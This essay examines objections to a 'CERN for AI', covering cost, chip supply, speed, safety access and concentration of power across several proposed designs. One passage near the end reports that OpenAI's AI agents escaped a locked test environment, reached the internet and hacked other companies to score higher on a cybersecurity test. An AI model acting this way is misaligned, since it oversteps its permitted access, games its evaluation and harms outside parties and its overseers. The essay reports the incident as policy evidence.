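# Objections to a "CERN for AI": why a central international AI lab may not work

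## What a "CERN for AI" means and how AI differs from particle physics

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed public institution through which several countries would jointly fund work on artificial intelligence. The model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Scientists, politicians and writers on AI safety have proposed versions of it since 2017, but these have little in common beyond the name. Some proposals call for a laboratory that builds the world's most powerful AI, others for a safety institute, and others for computers for university researchers. Critics object on grounds of cost, speed, safety and politics. Their most basic objection is that AI differs so much from particle physics that CERN's record is a poor guide to how an AI version would fare.

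Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. Its member states, 24 by early 2025, fund it. Its staff build and run particle accelerators, and physicists from universities around the world use them for experiments. The best-known result is the confirmation of the Higgs boson in 2012. Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits the work to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", excludes work for military requirements, and requires CERN to make its results generally available.

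Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a CERN for AI and credit the original's success to six attributes:

1. A treaty between governments established it, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It is independent of direct control by industry, by any one country and by bodies such as the European Commission, and it takes only public money.
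3. Each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body.
4. Its funding is large and long-term, because the treaty binds the members, so projects can run for decades.
5. It brings talent, money and equipment together in one place.
6. Scientists from all the member states come for a while and then return to their universities and companies with what they have learned.

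All six describe an organisation, and none mentions physics. They are also an advocate's reading of a single case. In Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), a historian of the laboratory partly attributes its status as a symbol of cooperation to the push for European unity after the war and the glamour of the atom in the early 1950s, circumstances that copying its design cannot recreate.

### Where the label came from

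Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, made the comparison in a 2017 New York Times article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. He wrote that university labs were too small for a problem like teaching machines to read, which needs simultaneous advances in parsing sentences, representing knowledge and drawing inferences. Corporate labs, he argued, had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He looked "with envy" at CERN and proposed an international mission on machine reading whose results would be a public good. He also proposed the idea that year at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

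Part of that case no longer holds, because private companies have since built systems that read and summarise text. In October 2023 Marcus restated the rest, now with safety in mind, arguing that some problems are too complex for one lab and too unprofitable for the large companies.

Others have used the phrase for different projects. CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, has used it since 2018 for publicly owned AI infrastructure and research, according to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, included a version of it in her political guidelines of July 2024. The Commission now compares its own computing programmes to CERN, but Hoos and Irgens object that they look nothing like it. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, complained that earlier proposals had focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science. Two years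 later, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026) made a proposal of that kind in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, calling for publicly funded AI systems, free at a basic level, for academic researchers. CERN has also signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a model trained on simulated particle collisions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, but that model is meant for CERN's own field and is not a "CERN for AI" of any kind.

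### Four designs under one name

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. A summary of its findings appears in the discussion under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, in a reply that the post's author wrote with the help of the chatbot Claude. By that account the phrase has four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These match, roughly, four designs:

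- An exclusive joint project would be the only body with permission to build the most advanced AI. Other developers would merge into it or stop. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, described a facility that would host all frontier training runs, alongside an inspectorate with the power to cut countries off from chip imports.
- A catch-up lab would build its own advanced models while private companies carry on. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the most detailed European plan for one, beginning with Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for a partnership of "AI bridge powers".
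- A joint safety centre would study and test AI systems without trying to build the strongest ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) contains a proposal for an "AI Safety Project", which would give leading researchers computing resources and access to advanced models so that they could work on technical protections.
- A shared computing facility would let outside researchers and firms use publicly funded AI computers for their own projects. ICAIN, a network that Switzerland launched, pools computing power, data and expertise in this way, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that it goes by the name "CERN for AI".

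The Simon Institute's fourth meaning is broader than the exclusive joint project, because countries could build a frontier model together without stopping others from building their own. The LessWrong author reports that almost nobody openly argues for the exclusive version. Its defenders include the Future of Life Institute and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In a 2023 course project comparing CERN with proposed AI counterparts, Wright warned that the familiar name can mislead people into thinking they know how to build the institution.

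### The objection from analogy

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. CERN's research had little direct commercial or military value, so governments could share it without losing an advantage.
2. CERN could publish its results, so no member had to worry about who else saw them.
3. CERN needed one machine that no member would pay for alone, so each gained something by joining that it could not get by staying out.
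4. Frontier AI is a commercial product and dual-use, meaning that people can turn it to civilian or to military and criminal ends. Its makers keep much of it secret. The compute behind it (chips, data centres and power) comes in modules that a buyer can put almost anywhere.
5. CERN's success is therefore weak evidence that an AI version would succeed.

An AI laboratory might still work, but its supporters would have to show why without relying on CERN's record.

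### Harmless physics and the politics behind it

The first premise is true of CERN's research but misleading about its field. The historian Krige (2004) writes in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* that high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research in the late 1940s. Discussing physics meant discussing reactors, bombs and state secrets. According to Shells and Pebbles, the scientists involved knew that nuclear energy research was too sensitive for governments to share, and chose an accelerator instead because it was expensive and had little or no direct military use.

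Isidor Rabi, the American physicist whose resolution at a UNESCO meeting in June 1950 opened the way for CERN, was firm that Europe should copy the organisation of Brookhaven but leave out its research reactor. Nine universities jointly ran Brookhaven, a New York laboratory that also had an accelerator. Rabi thought that with a reactor on site, each government would guard its own interests and its private dealings with Washington, and the joint effort would fail. Krige (2005), in *CERN’s Early History Revisited*, added that a reactor would also have shut out West Germany.

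This history strengthens the objection, because AI today resembles the whole of nuclear physics in 1950, including its weapons and industrial promise, and a frontier model is more like a reactor than an accelerator. Hoos and Irgens instead say that the twelve countries needed control of atomic technology for recovery and sovereignty, much as Europe now needs control of AI. But CERN could not have supplied atomic technology, because its founders had excluded it from CERN's work. European countries pursued it in national programmes, and six of them set up a separate body, Euratom, in 1958.

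A defender of the analogy can reply that security politics were part of CERN from the start. Seifert, in an informal history he labels "~propaganda", writes that the United States backed the laboratory to tie in West Germany and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe, and guesses that it may have delayed the French bomb by two to ten years. Krige's research supports much of this. Rabi acted with the State Department's authorisation. American officials wanted West German physics to recover inside an international structure that confined it to non-military work. They valued European basic science because American weapons had drawn on it before, and they saw an open laboratory as a place to find out discreetly what Soviet and other scientists could do. However, Krige's account contains no plan to delay the French bomb, and Seifert's figure is best treated as conjecture. Washington also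 did not invent the project. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, pointed out in *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005) that Rabi's declaration largely summed up earlier European efforts, and Krige agreed that many people contributed.

So governments had strong security reasons to found CERN, but the research itself gave them little to fight over, and the first premise holds in that narrower form. Krige concludes that any world accelerator modelled on CERN would have to suit the foreign policy of both the United States and Europe. The history suggests that AI proposals would struggle to meet a similar condition. In 1950 the United States stood to gain from a stronger European laboratory, but many supporters of a European AI lab want to end their dependence on American companies, a goal the US government is less likely to support.

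### Publication and secrecy

In 2017, Marcus admired CERN partly for its openness. Frontier AI has since become less open. Koukoulopoulos gives the example of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than anything it offers the public.

A public laboratory would have no shareholders to protect, so it could drop commercial secrecy, but it would still have safety reasons for secrecy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how to secure a single state-backed project, lists the dangers that worry experts, including help with new biological weapons and shifts in the balance of power that set off military escalation. Even a public laboratory could not give everyone access to models that posed such dangers. The Future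 of Life Institute accepts this limit, and its plan would let models leave the central facility only under the inspectorate's supervision. That differs from the rule on sharing results in CERN's Convention.

The premise applies less to work that doesn't involve building frontier models. Scientists who use public computers to study proteins or prove theorems can publish what they find. They may want privacy until they publish, and Koukoulopoulos asks for strong guarantees that unpublished ideas will not leak into other people's systems.

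### One machine

The third premise makes one claim about money and another about engineering, and they hold up to different degrees. The financial contrast with CERN holds for the world as a whole, because private companies already pay for frontier AI, but not for most countries. Governments that are behind in AI still have the same reason to pool money that CERN's members had. Pataki and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, argue that the best AI chips cost more than any single European country or company can afford, and estimate that a European project would cost €30 billion to €35 billion.

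The engineering difference weakens the analogy even in Europe. Unlike a collider, a data centre can be useful when only half of it is built. Governments can buy compute in stages, rent it, or insist on having it on their own soil. Pataki, Reddel and colleagues at the Centre use this flexibility in their plan, which has one hub for talent and between one and five separate hubs for compute. The plan is easier to agree on because more countries get something to host. It may also be easier to abandon, because a country with a compute hub on its territory would be in a good position to keep the chips, whereas a country that leaves CERN leaves the accelerator behind.

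There are other reasons to work in one place. Hoos and Irgens want a critical mass of people, and CERN's experience is relevant to that. The Future of Life Institute's single facility is meant to control who trains which models, a problem CERN's experience doesn't address.

### Copying the organisation without the science

Supporters concede much of this, but they want to copy how CERN is governed and funded, which does not require AI research to resemble collider research. Hoos and Irgens say there may be no better organisational model and funding approach for a European AI centre than CERN's. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) state in *Building CERN for AI* that the research structure cannot come from CERN. They look instead to ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme managers have wide freedom to back risky projects.

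A treaty can give a laboratory steady funding whether its staff collide protons or train models, which answers the cruder forms of the objection that AI is unlike particle physics. But supporters disagree about which parts of CERN to copy. Hoos and Irgens rely on purely public funding to protect the lab from private interests, while Petropoulos and colleagues would raise part of the money privately. CERN's success is only limited evidence for a plan that uses neither its research structure nor its funding rule.

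Rabi expected governments to accept a shared laboratory only if its equipment did not directly strengthen anyone's industry or army. If he was right, CERN's members could leave the science to scientists and let everyone read the results partly because little of immediate value was at stake. We can't tell from CERN's history whether the same governments would give that freedom to a laboratory making a strategic technology, because CERN's founders deliberately avoided testing this.

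### Which design the objection damages most

The differences between AI and particle physics matter least for a shared computing facility. Like CERN, it would run equipment for visiting researchers who publish their own results, and it would work nearly as well with its machines spread over several sites. The differences matter more for Koukoulopoulos's version, because he wants the computers to run frontier systems, which somebody has to build or license.

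A joint safety centre would also be much like CERN, since its members could share most research on protections without giving away a product. Its weakness is that, unlike CERN, which owns its accelerators, it would depend on companies for access to the models it studies. Chatham House raises this need in its discussion of a CERN-like safety body.

The first two premises do not hold for a catch-up lab, because a competitive model is a commercial and military asset that its owners would have reason to guard. The financial half of the third still holds. The lab could also start, as CERN did, with a group of willing neighbouring countries.

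The comparison with CERN is weakest for the exclusive joint project, which would build the most valuable and dangerous systems, could not publish freely, and would bring together companies that can already fund themselves. It would also need a monopoly, which CERN never had. CERN's larger members kept their own accelerators at home, and no government had to close a laboratory to join. Supporters can fairly say that their case rests on the dangers of a race between companies, not on CERN's record, but they then need another explanation of why the participants would agree. Brundage, who favours merging the leading efforts into one civilian project, says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the incentives of companies and states.

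## Whether a public lab could reach the frontier

Critics doubt that a catch-up lab could build competitive models while private companies kept building theirs, even if every government liked the plan. They argue that industry has the money, the chips and the people who know how to use them, and that a body answering to many governments would be too slow to close the gap. An exclusive joint project would avoid most of these problems by absorbing the companies, and a shared computing facility would not need to lead. A joint safety centre would not build frontier models, but it would need access to them, which is difficult for related reasons.

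### Money and chips

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) costed its 2024 plan in enough detail to test. Juijn and colleagues asked for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, and their items add up to €31.5 billion. The largest is €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". Buildings, cooling and power equipment would take €6.5 billion, the connections between chips €5 billion, energy €1.5 billion and other running costs €1 billion. The remaining €4.5 billion would cover 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 each a year.

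CFG chose that number of chips to match the leading companies by 2026, so OpenAI in late 2026 is a fair comparison. Each superchip contains two AI chips, so CFG's total is 400,000. Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, permits and company statements, covers OpenAI's largest site, in Texas, in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. It measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. The site's first building has about 50,000 chips of the type CFG wanted, equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. At that rate, CFG's 400,000 chips would be equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s, almost exactly what Epoch AI estimates for the whole site in November 2026.

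| | CFG's plan | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | €31.5 billion over three years, or €10.5 billion a year | About $50 billion on compute in 2026 |
| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | About 1.02 million, on one to five campuses | About 1.02 million at Abilene alone |
| Electrical power for the computers | 470 megawatts in the plan; about 820 at Abilene's ratio | 824 megawatts at Abilene |

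CFG therefore made a good estimate, two years ahead, of the size of a leading company's biggest site. The annual budgets are much further apart. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly four times the total annual budget CFG wanted, including staff. The gap in research capacity is probably smaller, because a company needs part of its compute to serve customers.

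CFG also seems to have budgeted for too little electricity. At its own price of €14 million per megawatt for buildings and equipment, the missing 350 megawatts would add about €5 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, power estimates for data centres are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. Even the low end of that range for Abilene is well above 470 megawatts.

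Some of OpenAI's competitors have far more to spend. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital spending of $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That is more than CFG's whole three-year budget. Alphabet expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the full year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Only part of this goes to frontier models. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, uses slightly under half of Google's computing power.

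This pace may not last. Alphabet's spending that quarter was 121% of the cash from its operations, and Rijo reports that it sold about $41 billion of stock and notes. If investors lost patience, a public lab with guaranteed funding would find it easier to catch up. But that would be luck, and few governments would commit €30 billion to a plan that depended on it.

### How long governments take

CERN took between four and five years to go from proposal to ratified treaty, depending on which proposal one counts from. The French physicist Louis de Broglie called for a shared European laboratory in December 1949, six months before Rabi's UNESCO resolution. The founding countries signed the Convention in 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957.

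Builders began clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024, a few weeks before von der Leyen included a version of a CERN for AI in her political guidelines. The first building was running 16 months later. All eight buildings were probably running by November 2026, when Europe still had no laboratory of the kind CFG described.

The amount governments need to spend rises while they negotiate. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Another three years at that pace would multiply it by about 35, and four and a half years by about 200. Growth will probably slow before then, but Epoch AI still projects that in January 2028 a single Meta site will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, more than three times the computing power in CFG's plan.

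Europe has failed at a similar effort before. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a post on the European economy blog Silicon Continent, describes how France and Germany set out in 2005 to build a rival to Google called Quaero. They disagreed, Germany split off its own programme, and both projects had ended by 2013. This is only one case, but it is awkward for supporters of a larger partnership because even two governments did not agree.

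One good reply from supporters to the objection about speed is that a European lab doesn't need a new treaty. Petropoulos and colleagues commissioned a legal analysis that favoured a Joint Undertaking, which the EU can already create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That would avoid years of ratification, but not the bargaining over money and sites. It would also tie the lab more closely to EU institutions than Hoos and Irgens want.

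The other answer is that chips are quick to install. Chatham House points out that AI computers are modular, so a new institute could expand much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects did. Abilene's capacity, for example, grew eightfold in about 13 months, one or two buildings at a time. But a newcomer has to get the chips first. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes a shortage at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. AI chips took 9% of the output of its key production process in 2025 and are forecast to take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies hold contracts lasting several years, and a new buyer could not soon get the same terms. Governments can speed up construction with money and permits, but they have less influence over how soon TSMC fills an order.

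### Skills that go stale

Money and chips alone do not seem to be enough to reach the frontier. Meta was on course to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026 and offered some researchers more than $100 million, yet it was still failing to catch up in June, according to Silicon Continent.

People learn to train frontier models mainly by training them. A large run keeps tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. Some chips fail, and when performance suddenly drops, the team must work out whether the cause is a broken chip, bad data or a wrong setting before the problem wastes days of computing. A fix that works on one generation of chips may not work on the next, and companies publish little of what they learn. A team that stops for a year has only last year's methods, while its competitors have completed several more runs on newer machines. A public lab that trained one large model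 per funding round would keep falling behind in this way.

Silicon Continent argues that the companies may also be pulling ahead by using their own best models for research. A public lab would have to rely on the models the companies chose to sell. The same post acknowledges that this advantage may not last, and that other developers, including European ones, could catch up if progress slowed.

The lab could try to solve this by hiring people who already have the skills. CFG's average of €500,000 per employee is generous for a public body, but twenty offers on Meta's scale would cost more than its entire annual staff budget. Beyond pay, Chatham House warns that some researchers would find a public institute less attractive if it lagged behind in understanding and using the most capable systems. The lab would then need good models to attract the people who could build them.

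CFG proposes to break this circle with compute. Juijn and colleagues argue that academics left for industry largely because they wanted to test ideas on a scale that universities could not afford, so a lab with enough chips could win some of them back. Others might come for the mission. Hoos has described a CERN for AI as a "beacon" for global talent, and Chatham House reports the view that public benefit would draw top researchers who do not want purely commercial work. The mission could plausibly attract some people, particularly those who distrust the companies. It is less clear that it would attract the few hundred engineers who have recently trained a frontier model, because many of them already believe that their current work matters.

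CFG knew most of this, and advised Europe not to compete with the American companies on their current methods. It proposed three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches instead, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. If one of these worked, the companies' experience with today's methods would matter less. CFG accepted that any of them might fail, and expected that a successful one would still need a great deal of compute. In the later blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues added that the lab need not lead from its first day. They were encouraged by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently built a strong model with relatively few resources.

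By 2026 one of CFG's co-authors had changed position. In a comment at Silicon Continent, where Garicano and Saa-Requejo had published their article, the co-author wrote of having "definitely moved away" from the idea that public money should pay for a direct rival to the leading companies. The co-author also argued that tests by outsiders show Chinese open models falling further behind, possibly for lack of compute, which would weaken the hopes that CFG had placed in DeepSeek. This is one author's view and not CFG's, and the co-author still thinks Europe should build more compute. But the concession is significant because this person helped design the most detailed European plan.

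### Whether a frontier model would pay

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the owner of the best model may earn surprisingly little from it, which would apply to the lab if it succeeded. A business customer can switch to another company's model by changing a setting. The customer also gains nothing from using the same model as everyone else, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hold prices down further. Their article compares MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model priced at $1.15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25.

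Suppliers can also charge model makers high prices, since few companies can replace Nvidia or TSMC. A company that wants to stay ahead has to put its income into the next training run, and the cost of training has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The two writers compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings on keeping its lead, and needed a rescue by 1980. They expect most of the profit from AI to go to chip suppliers and to firms that reorganise their work around it.

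The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and its first operating profit, of about $559 million. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think it is too early to draw strong conclusions from those figures, but concede that the leader may profit after all from some uses, such as programming.

The Silicon Continent post *Nineteen thoughts* argues that a slightly better model can be worth far more than a slightly worse one, because a small edge often decides who wins in financial trading, legal disputes and competition between firms. On this view, the second-best developer earns almost nothing, and a European public lab would spend billions catching up with no income in the meantime. The post notes that the reported revenue of Mistral, Europe's best-known model maker, was less than 1% of Anthropic's.

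Both arguments count against a public lab that hopes to pay for itself, but they lead to different advice about a cheaper one. In Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo called a European foundation model "a costly and likely futile ambition". They now want a coalition of middle powers to fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, so that American companies cannot overcharge customers or shut them out. A reader objected that if models are becoming cheap and interchangeable, Europe should buy them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo replied at Silicon Continent that they did not want to compete, only to keep some choice in an uncertain world. Their proposal makes sense if an older model remains a tolerable substitute, but if small differences in capability matter as much as *Nineteen thoughts* suggests, such a model would be of little use when the coalition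 needed it.

Governments also pay for things that make no profit, and CFG wanted its lab partly for security and for research on trustworthy AI. The more important question for governments is what happens if they have no model of their own.

### The cut-off of June 2026

That risk became concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, Martin (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The company disagreed, since its own tests had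 found only minor vulnerabilities.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls, a power that some European lawmakers called a "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

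Foreign users were without the models for less than three weeks, and for most of that time American customers were too. Silicon Continent argues that officials wanted to shut Fable down for everyone, and that an export control was the easiest way to do it. The post compares reliance on American AI with Europe's long and mostly comfortable reliance on Google, and suggests that Europe can protect itself by becoming too valuable a customer to lose. The post may be right about the motive in June, but it is less reassuring about the future, because the episode showed that Washington can cut off foreign users within days and for reasons they have no say in.

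The case for a public lab is stronger after June 2026, but a lab like CFG's would only reduce dependence on the United States. Its 200,000 superchips would come from Nvidia, an American company, and US export controls had mainly targeted chips until June. The lab would still help because a government can keep using chips it already has in its own data centre, whereas access to a model on someone else's computers can end overnight.

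A fallback model only has to be good enough for hospitals, ministries and companies to keep working until access returns, not the best in the world. That is a reason to build something like the model Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose, which would cost less than a frontier lab. It is uncertain how well such a model would serve, because *Nineteen thoughts* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was "painful to use" once its writers were used to Fable.

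### Access for a safety centre

A joint safety centre would need much less money than a catch-up lab, but the data, designs and engineering methods behind commercial models are trade secrets. Chatham House points out that a centre would rely on companies to share them unless the law required disclosure, as safety rules do in the aerospace industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voluntarily committed to giving selected researchers access. Even when a company publishes its safety concerns, outsiders learn of them late.

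Fuller access creates a security risk because researchers who design tests may need to copy a model, and a copy could leak to competitors or spread before anyone has tested it properly. Chatham House thinks this matters less for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because researchers can do much of that work on older systems. It matters more for tests of dangerous abilities, which are of little use unless they are run on the newest models.

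The centre might also recruit safety researchers away from the companies, where they can best understand the systems and see problems as they arise. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raised this worry in 2023, along with the one about security. How serious it is depends on whom the centre hires. Hiring academics who previously had no access to frontier models would be a net gain, but someone who left OpenAI's safety team might learn less at the centre than they did at OpenAI.

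In its favour, a centre could compare models from several companies, which no single company can do, and Chatham House thinks its international status might help it negotiate access. The events of June 2026 make such access less certain. The American order would have shut out a centre's foreign researchers even if they worked in the United States, while US federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos back. Anthropic has since promised to let the US government examine its frontier models before release, but an international centre would still have to negotiate such an arrangement.

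## Whether a joint lab would make AI safer or more dangerous

Many supporters want a joint lab because they think companies are racing towards systems that nobody can control. Some critics share that fear but argue that the lab would speed up the race or put too much power in one place, and that its scientists would know no better than the companies how to make very capable AI safe. The strength of these arguments depends largely on whether private companies would keep developing AI alongside the lab.

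### One more competitor

The argument about speed applies mainly to a catch-up lab, which would add another developer trying to get ahead. Companies might respond by releasing models sooner and testing them less, and the lab's own staff would face pressure to show results to the governments paying for it. Each extra developer also raises the chance that somebody builds a system they can't control.

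The objection that a joint lab would make companies hurry rests on a weak premise, that they would feel competition from it. Critics also say that a public lab would lag behind, but the further it lags, the less reason companies have to hurry because of it, so critics cannot fully maintain both objections. The chip shortage weakens the argument further, because for some years the lab would be buying chips that companies would otherwise have used. A lagging lab could still do harm by publishing methods that the leading companies lacked, but that risk depends on its publication policy.

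Competition can also improve safety. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products when customers can tell the difference. Forethought does not claim to know whether these effects outweigh the pressure to cut corners. The speed argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a catch-up lab would slow anyone down, but weaker reason to think it would make the race much faster.

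### Removing the competitors

Some supporters answer the argument by making the lab exclusive. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The plan has four main parts:

1. Member countries ban all outside training runs above a set amount of computing, for which the proposal suggests 10^24 arithmetic operations.
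2. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' runs, block larger ones, and members check each other's enforcement.
3. Members keep a directory of advanced chips and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stay out or break the rules.
4. Researchers inside the consortium try to match existing models with designs they can prove safe. If they succeed, they move slowly to more capable systems. If they fail, they stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

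The ban would do more than the lab to end the race. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, also relies on a global cap on computing so that the consortium's researchers can work without competitors.

Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the cap would need to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Meanwhile, ordinary models have grown. A later plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, sets its limit at 10^27 operations, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A cap at MAGIC's level would now ban many everyday commercial models, and each reduction would ban more. The MAGIC proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

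Brundage would reach a similar end by merging existing efforts in stages. A small group of companies and countries would begin by designing chips and data centres secure against theft, even by a hostile state. They would then cooperate on safety research, test each other's models and agree on the conditions for going further. They would pool computing power and trade secrets only after these steps, to build systems well beyond human ability, and would finally distribute weaker versions around the world. Members could commit gradually. For example, one company might contribute 1% of its compute, a rival might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed would protect those who joined early.

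The order matters because Brundage expects the merged project to speed AI up. Each company has much less than half of the relevant compute and seems to know methods that the others don't, so combining them should produce stronger models. He calls this the most dangerous step if members take it carelessly, although he thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present race. He hopes a project with a very large lead could slow down when safety work fell behind, but admits that capable outsiders would limit how long it could wait. If members rushed the security and safety stages, AI development would speed up without much of the protection those stages are meant to provide.

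### The realistic version and the useful one

The LessWrong author who calls a CERN for AI a distraction argues that the politically realistic version, a catch-up lab, would probably do little for safety. The version that would help combines a pause with a merger of the leading companies, and governments and companies are unlikely to agree to it. The author would support this version if it were credibly on offer, but thinks that the heads of the companies have too much ego to accept it and that even Mistral would resist. The author therefore argues that campaigners should ask for binding international limits instead.

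The author's case assumes that AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. An incident in July 2026 supports this only in part. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stricter rules might have forced OpenAI to contain the agents better, but would not have given it a reliable way to train agents that never attempt such a thing. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws raised both problems, warning that researchers may be unable to stop models "going rogue" and urging the companies to slow down together.

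A government can forbid a training run without understanding the model, so the premise holds if the aim is to prevent a dangerous system, but not if the aim is to build a safe one. Some enforcement also needs research, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit they cannot measure.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026, addressed that gap. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and OpenAI endorsed the idea (both statements quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee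 Open Letter*). In September, other major developers backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

These calls make a coordinated slowdown seem more plausible than when the companies opposed or ignored the idea, but they give much less support to a merger. The July statement asks only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and its signers disagree among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would leave the companies separate and make them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even this proposal got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according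 to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

The LessWrong author is still right that the merger is unlikely, but less clearly right about the pause. This is also a problem for supporters of an exclusive lab, because if companies could slow down together while remaining separate, they would already have the extra time a merger is meant to give them.

### Power without competitors

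An exclusive lab would end the race by giving whoever controlled it abilities that nobody else could match. Forethought's best guess is that putting all Western AGI development into one project would be harmful on balance, mainly for this reason. If the project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would be relatively weaker. It would also work more closely with the US government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but a powerful enough project might ignore them, whereas it could not simply ignore a strong competitor.

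Forethought holds this view tentatively and thinks nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. Its analysis assumes a less than 10% chance that AI escapes human control with disastrous results. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

Only some of Forethought's points about a national project apply to an international one. An exclusive international lab would also lose the benefits of competition, but its ties to any one government would be weaker because several governments would be watching each other. Forethought's worry that China would speed up in response applies mainly if China stays out. Most of the argument doesn't apply to a catch-up lab, which would leave the companies in place and add another independent centre of expertise.

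### Who could stop a training run

Much then depends on how the governments would make decisions. Chatham House suggests using CERN's council as a template to prevent any one country from abusing its position. Each member state has two delegates but only one vote, and the council decides by simple majority.

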